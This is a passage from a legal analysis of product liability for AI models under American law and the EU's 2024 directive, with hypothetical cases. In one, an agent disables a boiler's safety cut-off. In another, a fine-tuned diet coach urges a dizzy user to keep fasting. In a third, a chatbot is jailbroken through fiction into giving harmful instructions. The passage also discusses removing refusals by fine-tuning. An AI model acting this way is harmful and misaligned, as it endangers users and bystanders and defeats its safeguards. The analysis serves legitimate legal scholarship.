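The third condition also favors warnings about hosted models. The developer can message every business customer or show a notice in the chat window, and a deployer can then remove a tool or add a check. For an open-weight model, the developer can update the download page, but somebody who downloaded the model a year ago may never return to that page. Steenson notes that a seller without sales records may have to use the public media instead. A developer could do the same, and programmers are probably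 easier to reach this way than ventilator owners because they follow news about the models they use.

The burden in the fourth condition is small when a developer can send one message to all its customers. Tracing the users of an open-weight model could be expensive, while a public notice would cost little. But a notice that a model can help with a particular crime may attract people who want to commit it, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot fix copies those people already have.

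### One sale or many

Section 10 matters less if each use of a hosted model counts as a new distribution. Suppose a developer releases a model in January and learns in March that agents built on it sometimes disable safety devices, a risk that nobody could have foreseen in January. The developer gives no warning and updates the weights in May without fixing the problem, and a resident is injured in June.

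| Date of distribution | What the developer knew then | Warning claim |
|---|---|---|
| First release, in January | Nothing about the risk | Section 10 only, with all four conditions |
| Latest update, in May | The risk found in March | Ordinary warning claim under section 2(c) |
| The session that caused the injury, in June | The risk found in March, and anything learned since | Ordinary warning claim under section 2(c) |

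The later dates would help the resident's design claim as well.

There is a good argument for treating an update as a new distribution when it changes the weights, because customers then receive a different model. But there is little law on this. Crootof points to *In re Old Carco*, a 2017 bankruptcy case about a software update for Jeeps. The update addressed a tendency to shift into neutral without the driver's input, but it disabled some four-wheel-drive functions. The judge noted that the update might support a separate claim but did not decide the question.

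Treating each session as a new distribution is a bigger step. Leasing offers some support, since the judge in the golf car case had already predicted that New Hampshire would apply strict liability to companies that lease out defective products. A company that rents out the same golf car every weekend supplies it again each time, and a subscription to a hosted model is arguably similar. But a court might see one continuing relationship that began when the customer signed up, or treat the arrangement as a service. If it is a service, the claim would be for negligence, and the court could look directly at what the developer did in June.

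The statutes and tests do not settle the matter because they were written for other products. Crootof observes that all the usual design tests "assume a static product design". Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* describes New Jersey's statute as covering dangers that a seller discovers or should discover after a product "leaves its control". That wording fits downloaded weights well, but a hosted model stays under its developer's control.

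Courts that worry about an endless duty to warn may prefer the January date. That worry has less force here because a hosted model's developer does not have to search for people who bought a product years ago. An update to the weights seems the most natural point to set a new date of sale. Section 10 can govern most warnings between updates.

### Recalls and updates

American law is much more reluctant to make sellers take back or repair what they have sold. Under section 11 of the 1998 Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government specifically required the recall or the seller chose to start one, and the seller then acted unreasonably in carrying it out. Steenson explains that the drafters feared the cost of a recall every time somebody found a safer design, and that they thought government agencies were better placed to decide.

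The Michigan Supreme Court gave similar reasons in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc.* (1995), a case about a metal-bending press. The injured worker could already sue over the original design, and evidence about what the manufacturer did later might distract the jury from that claim. The court also reasoned that agencies and legislatures could better weigh the costs of a recall campaign.

Recalling a hosted model can be as simple as switching off the old version, so the expense that worried the drafters is often small, although customers who built products on that version may suffer. A developer that chooses to withdraw a model must do so with reasonable care. If it removed a dangerous version from its own app but forgot to remove it for business customers, it could be liable under section 11. The developer of an open-weight model can ask people to delete their copies but cannot make them do it.

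Scholars have focused mostly on updates, which can make a product safer without taking it away. Crootof recounts that in 2018, after criticism from *Consumer Reports*, Tesla used a software update to shorten its Model 3's stopping distance by nineteen feet. Courts have mostly refused to require such improvements. Crootof says that even firm critics of a duty to update accept it when the danger is so exceptional that a warning will not protect people, and the manufacturer can locate the owners or users and regain control of the product. Some of the strongest precedents involve aircraft, whose makers keep close, continuing relationships with their customers.

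Smith argues for broader duties because a precaution that would have been unreasonably costly when a maker had to find and repair each product by hand may be reasonable when the maker can fix all of them remotely. Crootof proposes a more limited duty for companies not to alter or disable a connected device in a way that creates a foreseeable risk of physical harm. She calls this the "mirror image" of a duty to update. It would cover a developer whose update removed a safeguard that users relied on, but not one that failed to add a safeguard.

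In a later article, *The Coming Connected-Products Liability Revolution*, Peck (2022) objects that current law does not necessarily make manufacturers responsible for upgrades. He expects courts to move toward asking what the manufacturer knew, what it should have done and when. He also predicts that they will stop requiring plaintiffs to prove a safer design, because it makes no sense to ask an injured person to improve millions of lines of code.

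A duty to update is easiest to defend for hosted models, because their developers keep control of them after release. Even then, a court would have to allow time for testing, since retraining a model to fix one behavior can damage another. The duty could also give developers a reason to release a model's weights to avoid it. The European Union's 2024 directive already makes manufacturers liable for failing to provide safety updates within their control, which goes much further than American courts have gone.

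### Warnings in the three cases

In Case A, the resident has a plausible warning claim against the model's developer if the developer knew, or should have known, that agents might disable safety devices. The right recipient of the warning was the firm that built the agent, because it could have locked the cut-off, while the resident could have done very little. Given the firm's expertise, a clear statement in the model's documentation would probably have been enough. If the developer learned of the problem only after release, all four conditions of section 10 could still be met, because it had the firm's contact details and scalding is a serious injury. The firm could not defend its own design by pointing to a warning, since it could so easily have blocked the agent's access to the cut-off.

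The user in Case B may do better with a warning claim against the original developer than with a design claim. Even if no more robust training method existed, the developer could have warned people who downloaded the weights that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training and that they should retest the model afterwards. If it gave that warning, the diet company is the more natural defendant. If the developer discovered the risk only later, a claim under section 10 might fail because the developer had no record of who had the weights, though it could easily have published a notice.

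The diet company may have put a notice in its app that the coach does not give medical advice. The notice would probably not protect the company from liability, because it could have trained the coach to respond safely. The coach also encouraged the user to keep fasting after the user reported the dizzy spells, which undercuts any general notice. Families suing OpenAI over ChatGPT have likewise combined failure-to-warn claims with design claims.

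A warning would have achieved almost nothing in Case C. The user knew what the instructions were for, and the bystander could not have known they existed. If the developer had already seen people use fictional scenes to get around its safeguards, it should have improved the safeguards, which it could have done on its own computers. The bystander therefore has to rely on a design claim or persuade a court to recognize a duty to update. A court that counted each session as a new distribution could reach much the same result under ordinary design law by asking whether the chatbot was reasonably safe on the day it gave the answer.

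## The European Union's 2024 directive

American courts normally judge a product as of the day of sale, and a plaintiff has to argue for any later date. European law has worked in much the same way. Under EU rules that apply from 9 December 2026, courts will also consider the moment when a manufacturer loses control of its product. A developer that hosts its own model may still have that control on the day somebody gets hurt.

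### From the 1985 directive to the new one

Under the EU's 1985 directive, a product was defective if it did not provide the safety a person was entitled to expect. Courts considered all the circumstances, including when the producer put the product into circulation. A producer could escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist at that time.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted "circulation" broadly. In *Veedfald* (2001), one hospital made a defective fluid, and another hospital run by the same municipality used it in treating a patient. The court held that the fluid had gone into circulation even though nobody had sold it. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) discusses the case because software companies also use products they make for themselves.

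The Institute, an independent organization that works on law reform, started pressing for an update in 2021 and published its own draft directive in June 2022. That year the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, proposed what became the 2024 directive and a separate AI Liability Directive. The second proposal would have made it easier for injured people to get evidence and prove claims for carelessness under national law. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

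Worries about innovation led to an exemption for non-commercial open-source software and a rule that lets a small software company agree with a larger manufacturer that the manufacturer will not pass on the cost of a claim. Hacker and Holweg, by contrast, object in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the rules cover too few kinds of harm. The 2024 directive provides compensation for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for professional purposes, and loss of private data, but not for discrimination, defamation or purely financial loss. Hacker and Holweg also think the Commission may have been hasty in withdrawing the second proposal.

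Members of the European Parliament still disagree about whether AI needs new liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that socialist and Green members called for such rules in October. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI safety law, was already a full rulebook.

### Which products and which countries

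As first published, the new directive covered products that reached the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continued to cover those that reached it before that date. Neither would have covered a product released on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

A directive sets out what law member states must pass, so an injured person will normally sue under national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law with less than four months left before the deadline. Twelve other states had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October,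 according to a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. In countries that miss the deadline, courts will have to apply older national law for a time.

Many models people will be using in 2027 came out before the deadline, so the 1985 directive continues to govern them unless a later change is large enough to count as a substantial modification. The 2024 directive's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that introduce and explain its articles, treat a substantially modified product as a new one. If the change comes through an update or an AI system's continuous learning, the new product counts as reaching the market when the change happens.

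If a developer releases a model in June 2026 and updates it in March 2027 only to correct the spelling of place names, the model stays under the old rules. The new rules would probably apply if the update let the model operate a customer's computer, a danger the developer hadn't considered in its first risk assessment. Product Law Perspective, a law firm's blog, suggests that any later "substantial modification or update" might bring a model under the new rules, but the directive's recitals support that only for substantial changes.

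It is less clear which rules apply when somebody opens an account in 2027 to use an unchanged model from 2026. The directive defines "placing on the market" as the first time a product becomes available in the EU. If all customers share one model on the same servers, that definition suggests the product was placed on the market in 2026 and the old rules apply. A new customer could argue that each account is a separate product, as each car of the same design is, and that the new rules apply.

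### Software, services and information

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists software among products in Article 4(1), while American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. According to a recital, it makes no difference whether the software is stored on a device or runs in the cloud. The recital gives AI systems as an example and treats their providers as manufacturers. It does not mention bare models, the files of weights that somebody else turns into a system, but Hacker and Holweg assume that the directive covers them too. This seems right, since a model is useful only when a computer runs it.

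Services as such remain outside the directive, so a court may have to decide whether a company supplied software to its customer or used the software to provide a service. The Institute compares the first case to driving your own car and the second to taking a taxi. It proposes asking who chose the software, who decides when it runs, who enters the input, and who is expected to check the output first. By these criteria, a companion chatbot is clearly a product. Even if a court called the whole offering a service, the company might be liable under *Veedfald* as the manufacturer of software it built for its own use. The Institute warns that the Court of Justice might not extend the case that far where software and service are closely interwoven.

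Information is not a product either. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful advice printed in a newspaper. A chatbot also produces text, so a developer might rely on this case. The Institute distinguishes between displaying information and generating it. In its example, a social media user posts a recipe for a horseradish poultice and mistakenly writes eight hours instead of eight minutes. A platform that only shows the post is in the same position as the newspaper. If the platform's AI writes the recipe, the injury comes from how the software works, and the exclusion for information does not apply.

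### One test for every defect

Article 7(1) keeps the basic test from 1985, under which a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect". It adds that a product is also defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. The directive doesn't separate manufacturing, design and warning defects, so if a chatbot gives a dangerous answer one time in a thousand, the parties don't have to argue about whether that answer departs from its intended design.

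The test resembles the American consumer expectations test, but it is more objective. A court asks what safety the public at large may expect, given the product's foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. An app for children must therefore be safer than one for engineers. Warnings count for less than in the United States. According to a recital, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

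In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, the Court of Justice allowed courts to treat a device as defective because it belonged to a series with a potential defect, without proof that the device itself was faulty. The 2024 directive's recitals adopt a similar rule for products from the same series as one already proven defective. This rule fits AI models unusually well, because proof that one unaltered copy has a dangerous tendency is effectively proof that all unaltered copies have it.

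Nobody yet knows whether a court may weigh risks against benefits. The Institute says the question will remain in dispute until the Court of Justice decides it. If courts may weigh them, a European case could closely resemble the American worked example about the chatbot filter. If not, the cost of the filter might matter only indirectly, through what the public can reasonably expect of a cheap or free chatbot.

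The Institute also thinks the directive can be read as not requiring an injured person to show that a safer design was possible. It would be enough that the product poses a risk people can reasonably expect it not to pose. Hacker and Holweg seem to assume a rule closer to American law, since they argue that following the best current practice indicates that no better reasonable design was available. The Institute's reading is closer to the wording of Article 7, but it could make almost any software defective if courts applied it carelessly. Software errors are common and partly unavoidable, as the Institute acknowledges, and the standard does not require absolute safety.

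### Learning, other products and control

Article 7(2) lists circumstances that a court must consider. Three of them bear directly on behavior that appears after release.

Article 7(2)(c) concerns a product's ability to keep learning or to acquire new features. According to the accompanying recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This plainly covers a system that keeps adjusting its own weights in use, but most of the models discussed so far have fixed weights between updates. A plaintiff could still argue that a model built to work with whatever tools a customer supplies has the ability to acquire new features. The wording allows this argument, but a court might treat the tools as part of someone else's product.

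Article 7(2)(d) fits scaffolding better. It requires courts to consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the product in question. A developer that sells access to a model for building agents can foresee that customers will connect it to browsers, payment systems and machines, so it cannot insist that a court consider only how the model behaves in a chat window with nothing connected.

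Under Article 7(2)(e), the relevant moment is still the day the product reached the market, unless the manufacturer keeps control after that day, in which case it is when control ends. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it carries out, authorizes or consents to a modification or the addition of a component, including an update. It also has control if it can supply updates, itself or through someone else.

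A hosted model is within its developer's control under either definition. The developer can still change it on the day of the injury, so a court should be able to judge it by the safety that people were entitled to expect that day. To get the same result, an American plaintiff would have to persuade a court to treat every update or session as a new distribution.

Open-weight models are harder to classify. The developer cannot change the copy on a customer's computer, but it can publish better weights at any time, and Article 4(5)(b) requires only the ability to supply updates. heise online's *EU directive*, a news report from December 2024, takes the rule literally and treats a manufacturer as in control as long as it can provide updates. On that reading, the developer of an open-weight model might keep control as long as it stays in business. A court could reasonably disagree, because a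 developer that can only offer a replacement has much less power over a product than one that can change it.

### Defects that arise after release

Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market, or arose later. This defense keeps the old cut-off. Article 11(2) removes the defense when the defect results from any of four things within the manufacturer's control: a related service, software (including updates), a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety", or a substantial modification.

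| What happened | Can the developer say the defect arose later? |
|---|---|
| The developer's update removed a safeguard from a hosted model | No |
| A hosted model's safeguard became inadequate and the developer did not update it | No, if an update was necessary to maintain safety |
| The model kept learning in use and became dangerous | Probably not, because the developer designed it to learn |
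| A company fine-tuned downloaded weights without the developer's consent | Yes, if the defect came from the fine-tuning |

The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, as a recital confirms, but a manufacturer that fails to supply a necessary one loses a defense. The practical effect on a developer is similar to that of an obligation to update, although the injured person still has to show that the product was defective.

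The same recital deals mainly with cybersecurity, but Article 11(2)(c) refers to safety in general, and an article prevails over a recital. This weakens any argument by a developer that the rule covers only security holes. The recital does help developers of open-weight models, because a manufacturer is not liable for a missing security update if it cannot control the update's supply or installation, for instance when the product's owner never installs it. A developer that publishes a corrected model has probably done enough, even if thousands of people keep the old one.

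Under Article 7(3), releasing a better version of a product does not by itself make the earlier version defective, so a developer that updates a model to block a newly discovered jailbreak is not admitting that the earlier model was defective.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The defense in Article 11(1)(c) gives little protection to a developer if the dangerous tendency was in the weights from the start, as it usually is with revealed and unguarded behavior. The developer then has to rely mainly on the development risk defense in Article 11(1)(e). Under that defense, a manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

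Under the directive's text, a software developer can still use the defense in Article 11(1)(e), though law firms describe its limits differently. Product Law Perspective writes that a manufacturer cannot use it when the defect comes from software, updates, missing updates or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, which would make the defense nearly useless to the developer of a hosted model. But those four exceptions are in Article 11(2), which begins "By way of derogation from paragraph 1, point (c)" and does not mention point (e). Exceptions to point (e) appear in Article 18, which lets member states restrict or exclude the defense under certain conditions. Reed Smith describes only these national exceptions.

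The defence in Article 11(1)(e) may be hard to prove, though, because it depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the particular company knew. The Court of Justice had already read the 1985 directive this way in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). The test also doesn't mention the cost of finding a defect. American warning law considers what reasonable testing would have revealed, but the EU defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect. If published methods for drawing out a model's abilities would have exposed the tendency, a developer could not easily excuse itself by saying that those methods were expensive.

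The defense also depends on timing, because Article 11(1)(e) refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A developer might read the "or" as letting it choose the earlier date. The recital on this defense mentions only the period of control, which suggests that a manufacturer still in control has to keep up with new knowledge. In the earlier example of a hosted model released in January, the risk that its agents would disable safety devices came to light only in March. On the second reading, which is the better one, the defense covers an injury in February but not the one in June.

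National laws on the defense will differ. According to Reed Smith, Finland does not allow it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A developer could therefore win a case in Germany but lose in Finland with the same model and evidence.

### Proving the defect and the cause

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive makes this easier in several ways. Once a claim looks plausible, Article 9 allows a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in an understandable form. American plaintiffs can also demand documents, but this is a considerable change in some European countries.

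Under Article 10(2), a court presumes a defect if the company does not disclose the evidence it should, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The second ground could eventually make breaches of the AI Act important in injury cases, although Stanciuc notes that lawmakers have delayed a core part of that law. A court also presumes causation if the product is defective and such a defect typically causes that kind of damage.

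Article 10(4) is probably the most useful provision for people injured by AI systems. If a person faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its causal link to the harm even after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, they only have to show that the defect or the link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology and state that the person need not explain the AI system's particular characteristics.

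Hacker and Holweg go too far in calling this a "far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof" for machine learning. The person still has to show likelihood, the company can rebut the presumption, and the recital expressly states that the aim is to avoid a reversal. California's rule in *Barker* goes further in one respect, because the manufacturer must justify the design once it has contributed to the harm. The directive's practical effect will depend largely on how readily judges find the difficulty excessive. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording, and Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows it.

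### Harm that someone else helped to cause

Under Article 13(1), a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The recital gives the example of a person who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. If the vulnerability made the product less safe than the public was entitled to expect, the manufacturer pays in full, though it may be able to recover part of the money elsewhere under national law.

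A jailbreak looks very similar, because somebody exploits a weakness in the model's safeguards and hurts another person. But Article 13 only prevents a reduction of liability that already exists, so the injured person must first establish that the weakness was a defect and that it caused the damage. Both points are open to argument.

The recitals on defect count misuse as foreseeable if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Deliberately tricking a chatbot into helping with a crime hardly fits that description. The better argument for treating weak resistance to jailbreaks as a defect is the comparison with cybersecurity. The directive accepts that weak protection against intruders can be a defect, even though breaking into a computer is not a reasonable use of it. For the same reason, resistance to jailbreaks could be part of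 the safety that people expect.

The European Law Institute notes that software often causes harm through a human decision. EU law does not define the causal link, so national courts apply their own ideas about foreseeability and directness. A court in one country might hold that a criminal's choice breaks the causal chain, in which case Article 13 would not apply.

Article 13(2) allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person's own fault contributed to the harm. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot and is hurt by following its answer therefore has a much weaker claim than a bystander.

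### Who answers for a modified model

Under Article 8(2), a person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service counts as a manufacturer. The modifier has a defense under Article 11(1)(g) if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defense is easy to apply to a car with new brakes and an old steering column. But fine-tuning adjusts weights that contribute to many behaviors, so a modifier may find it hard to prove that any part of the model was unaffected.

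Article 4(18) defines a substantial modification by reference to product safety rules where those set a threshold. Where they do not, the change must meet two conditions:

1. It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

If a careful developer foresees in its risk assessment that customers will turn its model into a diet coach or a companion, such a change might not be substantial under the first condition. The customer would then not become a manufacturer under Article 8(2), but it would often be one anyway, because a company that builds and sells an app is the manufacturer of that app.

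The directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorizes or consents to it. Most open-weight licenses permit fine-tuning, at least for some purposes. If a general license counts as consent, the developer remains responsible for changes it never saw and cannot use the defense that the defect arose later. Under a recital, merely making it technically possible to connect another component is not consent, but the recital does not address express permission to modify. Courts may prefer to require consent to more specific changes, since otherwise a developer would be liable for any third party's version of its model.

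Hacker and Holweg want the AI Act and the 2024 directive to define "substantial modification" the same way, so that anyone who becomes a new "provider" under the Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the directive. Providers carry most of the Act's duties. In a consultation document, the EU's AI Office proposed that a company modifying a general-purpose model should become a provider if it used at least one third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original took 30 million units of computing power, the threshold would be 10 million. A company that used 1,000 units to remove the model's refusals would fall far below the threshold.

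The example shows why computing power is a poor measure of danger. Hacker and Holweg keep the threshold because it is clear, but add a check of the likely consequences, and either can make a modification substantial. Under their test, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive is not substantial. Light fine-tuning usually isn't either, unless it uses biased or risky data or unintentionally makes the model behave worse. A jailbreak that alters the weights generally is substantial, even if it takes very little computing power.

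This test is much better for liability than a threshold alone. Its legal basis is less secure, because the AI Act's rule on substantial modifications concerns high-risk systems, and Hacker and Holweg extend it to general-purpose models by analogy. They accept that only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

To divide responsibility, Hacker and Holweg would run the same tests on the original and the modified model. If the original does not produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, the modifier alone would be liable. If it does, the original developer would be liable, and both may be if the modification made an existing problem worse. The comparison is practical if someone has kept a copy of the original, and Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository for this purpose. However, testing the original's answers would not reveal that harmless fine-tuning can undo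 its safety training. A court could look for this defect by comparing how several original models respond to the same fine-tuning.

### The open-source exemption

Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An open-source model that a university group publishes for research would normally qualify. If a company then builds the model into a commercial product, the company, not the university, is liable for the model's defects.

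The directive covers commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge", so an open-weight model is not exempt just because it is free to download. The developer's reasons for giving it away therefore matter. Some developers publish weights to attract customers to a paid hosted version, which looks commercial. A court might take a different view of a company that published an old research model it no longer used.

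The model must also be free and open source. A recital describes this as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, modify and redistribute. Some developers publish weights but keep the training data and code private, or forbid certain uses. It is unclear whether publishing the weights alone is enough, and a license that restricts use makes the exemption harder to claim.

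### The directive applied to the three cases

Suppose that all three products reached the EU market after 8 December 2026.

In Case A, the firm that built the heating agent is its manufacturer. People are entitled to expect that a heating controller will not disable a boiler's safety cut-off, and the resident does not have to propose a better design. Disabling the cut-off may even be an obvious malfunction, in which case the court would presume the defect. If the firm claims that it only provided a heating service, the resident can cite *Veedfald*.

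The model's developer may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. Article 7(2)(d) helps the resident, because the developer could foresee that customers would connect the model to equipment. The developer's best defense is Article 11(1)(f), which protects a component maker when the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design. This defense has a good chance of succeeding, because the firm gave the agent a target and left the cut-off unprotected. It is weaker if the model tends to remove obstacles in many different agents, since the model would then be the common cause. If both companies are liable, the resident can claim the full amount from either one.

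The diet company in Case B is the manufacturer of its app, whether or not its fine-tuning was a substantial modification. As under American law, the app falls short of what ordinary people may expect, and a general notice will not change that. The company might ask for its liability to be reduced because the user ignored obvious symptoms, but the app encouraged the user to ignore them.

The original developer may be exempt if it released the weights non-commercially. Otherwise, it can argue that the defect arose later. The comparison that Hacker and Holweg propose supports this argument, because the original model recommends seeing a doctor. The user could reply that the developer's license authorized fine-tuning, which would keep the modification within the developer's control. The user could also argue that the defect was the fragility of the safety training, which existed from the start.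 The second argument seems stronger, because it does not make the developer answerable for everything that licensees do. The user would still need to show that the public is entitled to expect safeguards that survive ordinary fine-tuning. A court may find that expectation unrealistic if all open-weight models lose their safeguards this easily.

In Case C, the bystander can sue despite never having used the chatbot, because the directive protects any natural person injured by a defective product. The developer cannot defend itself by claiming that the defect arose later, because it hosts the model and could have updated it. It probably cannot prove that the weakness was undiscoverable either, since presenting a forbidden request as fiction is a well-known trick. The newspaper case should not help the developer, because the chatbot composed the instructions itself.

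The bystander still has to prove a defect. The public can't expect current models to resist a determined user perfectly, but it may well expect a chatbot to withstand a familiar trick after refusing the same request. The more attempts and skill the jailbreak took, the weaker the claim. If the court finds a defect and a causal link under national law, Article 13 prevents the developer from reducing its liability by blaming the user. An American court might instead treat the user's crime as misuse or as a separate cause that ends the developer's responsibility.

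## Court decisions on goods altered, combined or misused after sale

Long before anyone sued over an AI model, American judges heard cases about dangers that arose after a product was sold. One employer cut a hole in a machine's safety gate, another removed the shut-off valve from a gas heater, and terrorists turned fertilizer into a bomb. In each case the manufacturer argued that it had sold a safe product and that somebody else had made it dangerous. Courts have often accepted this argument, but they disagree about its limits, particularly when the manufacturer could foresee the change.

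### A hole in the safety gate

The New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co.* (1980) strongly favors manufacturers. Gerald Robinson, who was 17, had worked at Plastic Jewel for about three weeks when his hand went through a hole in the safety gate of a plastic molding machine and the machine closed on it. Reed-Prentice had built the machine so that it could not run while the gate was open. Plastic Jewel had cut the hole, about 6 by 14 inches, in the gate's window because it wanted to mold beads onto a continuous nylon cord, which the closed gate made impossible.

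Reed-Prentice knew about the practice. Its representatives had seen two identical machines with holes in their gates at the factory. It had also written to Plastic Jewel to complain about the missing window, while refusing to change the design. Robinson's expert described two safer designs. According to the dissent, one would have cost $200 and the other $400 to $500, on a machine that sold for $28,000. The jury put 40% of the liability on Reed-Prentice.

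The court threw out the verdict, holding that a manufacturer is not liable when someone else substantially alters the product after sale and the alteration causes the injury. The machine was safe when Reed-Prentice sold it, and a manufacturer does not have to design a product "that is impossible to abuse". The court reasoned that foreseeability made no difference because Plastic Jewel had deliberately defeated a safety device. The judges feared that any other rule would make manufacturers liable for every injury involving their products. They accepted that workers hurt in this way may have nobody to sue, since workers' compensation law generally bars claims against an employer.

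Judge Fuchsberg dissented. The machine could not make Plastic Jewel's beads without the hole, so in his view Reed-Prentice had sold it knowing that the guard would be useless. He compared the sale to handing a loaded gun to a young boy.

Removing the refusals from an open-weight model by fine-tuning is very similar to cutting the hole, because somebody deliberately destroys a safeguard that the developer included. Under *Robinson*, the developer would probably defeat a design claim, even if it knew that people often do this. Case B is less similar because the diet company weakened the model's safety training by accident. Scaffolding differs from both because it leaves the weights unchanged and often uses the model as the developer hoped customers would.

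### Changes that the maker allowed for

New York courts have limited the *Robinson* rule. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc.* (1985), the Appellate Division stressed that Plastic Jewel, in *Robinson*, had permanently destroyed the gate, and that nobody could see this change as a way to make the machine more versatile or easier to clean. The state's highest court later described the resulting exception, which lets an injured person recover if the manufacturer purposely built the product to be usable without the safety feature.

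This exception could matter for AI. A developer that lets business customers switch off a content filter has built its product to work without that filter. The same is true of a developer that publishes one set of weights with safety training and another without it. Neither developer could easily argue that its customers altered the product as Plastic Jewel did.

In the New York case *Hoover v. New Holland* (2014), the owner of a post hole digger removed its plastic safety shield after years of use had damaged it beyond repair. The manufacturer relied on *Robinson*, but the court let the claim continue because the shield may have had a defective design. *Hoover* is a better precedent than *Robinson* for a model whose safety training fails after harmless fine-tuning, because the customer is using the product normally and the complaint is that the safeguard could not withstand that use.

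Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, describes a Florida case in which a Ford dealership sold a Mustang that another company, Roush Performance, had fitted with a supercharger. The car exploded in 2017, badly burning its owner, and experts never established the cause. Florida law lets a jury infer that a product was defective when sold if it malfunctions during normal use, and the jury awarded $103 million against Ford. An appeals court upheld the award in July 2026.

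This kind of inference would help people injured by AI, who may be unable to find the cause of a harmful answer among billions of weights. However, Rabb notes that the court focused on the weakness of Ford's arguments on appeal, so the decision gives limited support for using the inference whenever another company has modified a product.

### Foreseeable alterations in New Jersey

New Jersey holds manufacturers responsible for some alterations they could have foreseen. In *Soler v. Castmaster, Div. of HPM Corp* (1984), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered a machine that cast metal parts in a two-piece mold. As sold, the machine required the operator to press a button before each step. Manuel Soler's employer added a trip wire so that each finished part restarted the machine as it fell. Soler reached in to free a jammed part, and the mold closed on his hand.

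Castmaster built the machine without a safety gate or a device to cut the power while a worker's hands were inside. The employer had added a gate, but witnesses disagreed about whether it was open. Soler's expert testified that both protections were available at moderate cost when the machine was built, and that even the original version could have started by accident.

The trial judge dismissed the case because the trip wire had created "an entirely different functional machine". The Supreme Court of New Jersey sent it back for a jury to decide. It held that a manufacturer remains liable if a defect in the original design contributed to the accident, however much the product has changed since. The manufacturer can also be liable for the alteration itself if it could reasonably have foreseen the alteration and prevented or reduced the danger.

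*Soler* is the most useful of these decisions for thinking about scaffolding. An agent program keeps a model acting without anyone pressing a button, much as the trip wire kept the mold moving. Under *Soler*, a developer could not escape a design claim just because a customer had automated its model. The injured person would still have to show a defect in the original model, which is harder than showing that a machine lacked a gate.

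In *Brown v. United States Stove Co* (1984), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered an injury from a gas heater that had been altered after sale. Fred Brown's employer had removed the safety valve and related parts about fifteen years before the accident, and ran the heater at roughly 100 times its intended gas pressure. A sudden flare-up set Brown's clothes on fire. Brown's expert said the safety parts were too easy to unscrew because they used ordinary right-handed threads. Left-handed threads would have cost a few cents more and made removal harder.

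The court rejected the approach in *Robinson* and said that a jury could have found the design defective. It defined foreseeability by what a manufacturer could have expected from the industry's general experience when it made the product, so the lack of complaints in the company's own files was not a complete defense. Similarly, an AI developer in New Jersey could not ignore published research on how people remove safeguards because nobody had reported a problem with its own model.

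Brown still lost, because the evidence showed only that different threads would have made removal "more difficult". People determined enough to misuse a heater for fifteen years would probably have removed the parts anyway. Claims over open-weight models face the same serious obstacle. A safeguard that takes a week to remove instead of an hour might stop a curious user but not a committed criminal, so the injured person would need evidence about whoever removed it. Experiments on removing safeguards can help show how much effort removal takes.

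Justice Schreiber agreed that Brown should lose but thought the company owed no duty in the first place, since almost any human act is foreseeable. He also cited many decisions to show that most courts had sided with manufacturers when somebody removed a guard unnecessarily. The majority could cite decisions under California, Missouri and Oklahoma law to support its focus on foreseeability. New Jersey's rule seems fairer than New York's when a manufacturer knows exactly what its customers are doing, and *Brown* shows that New Jersey's rule does not make manufacturers pay for every alteration.

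### Warnings about a missing guard

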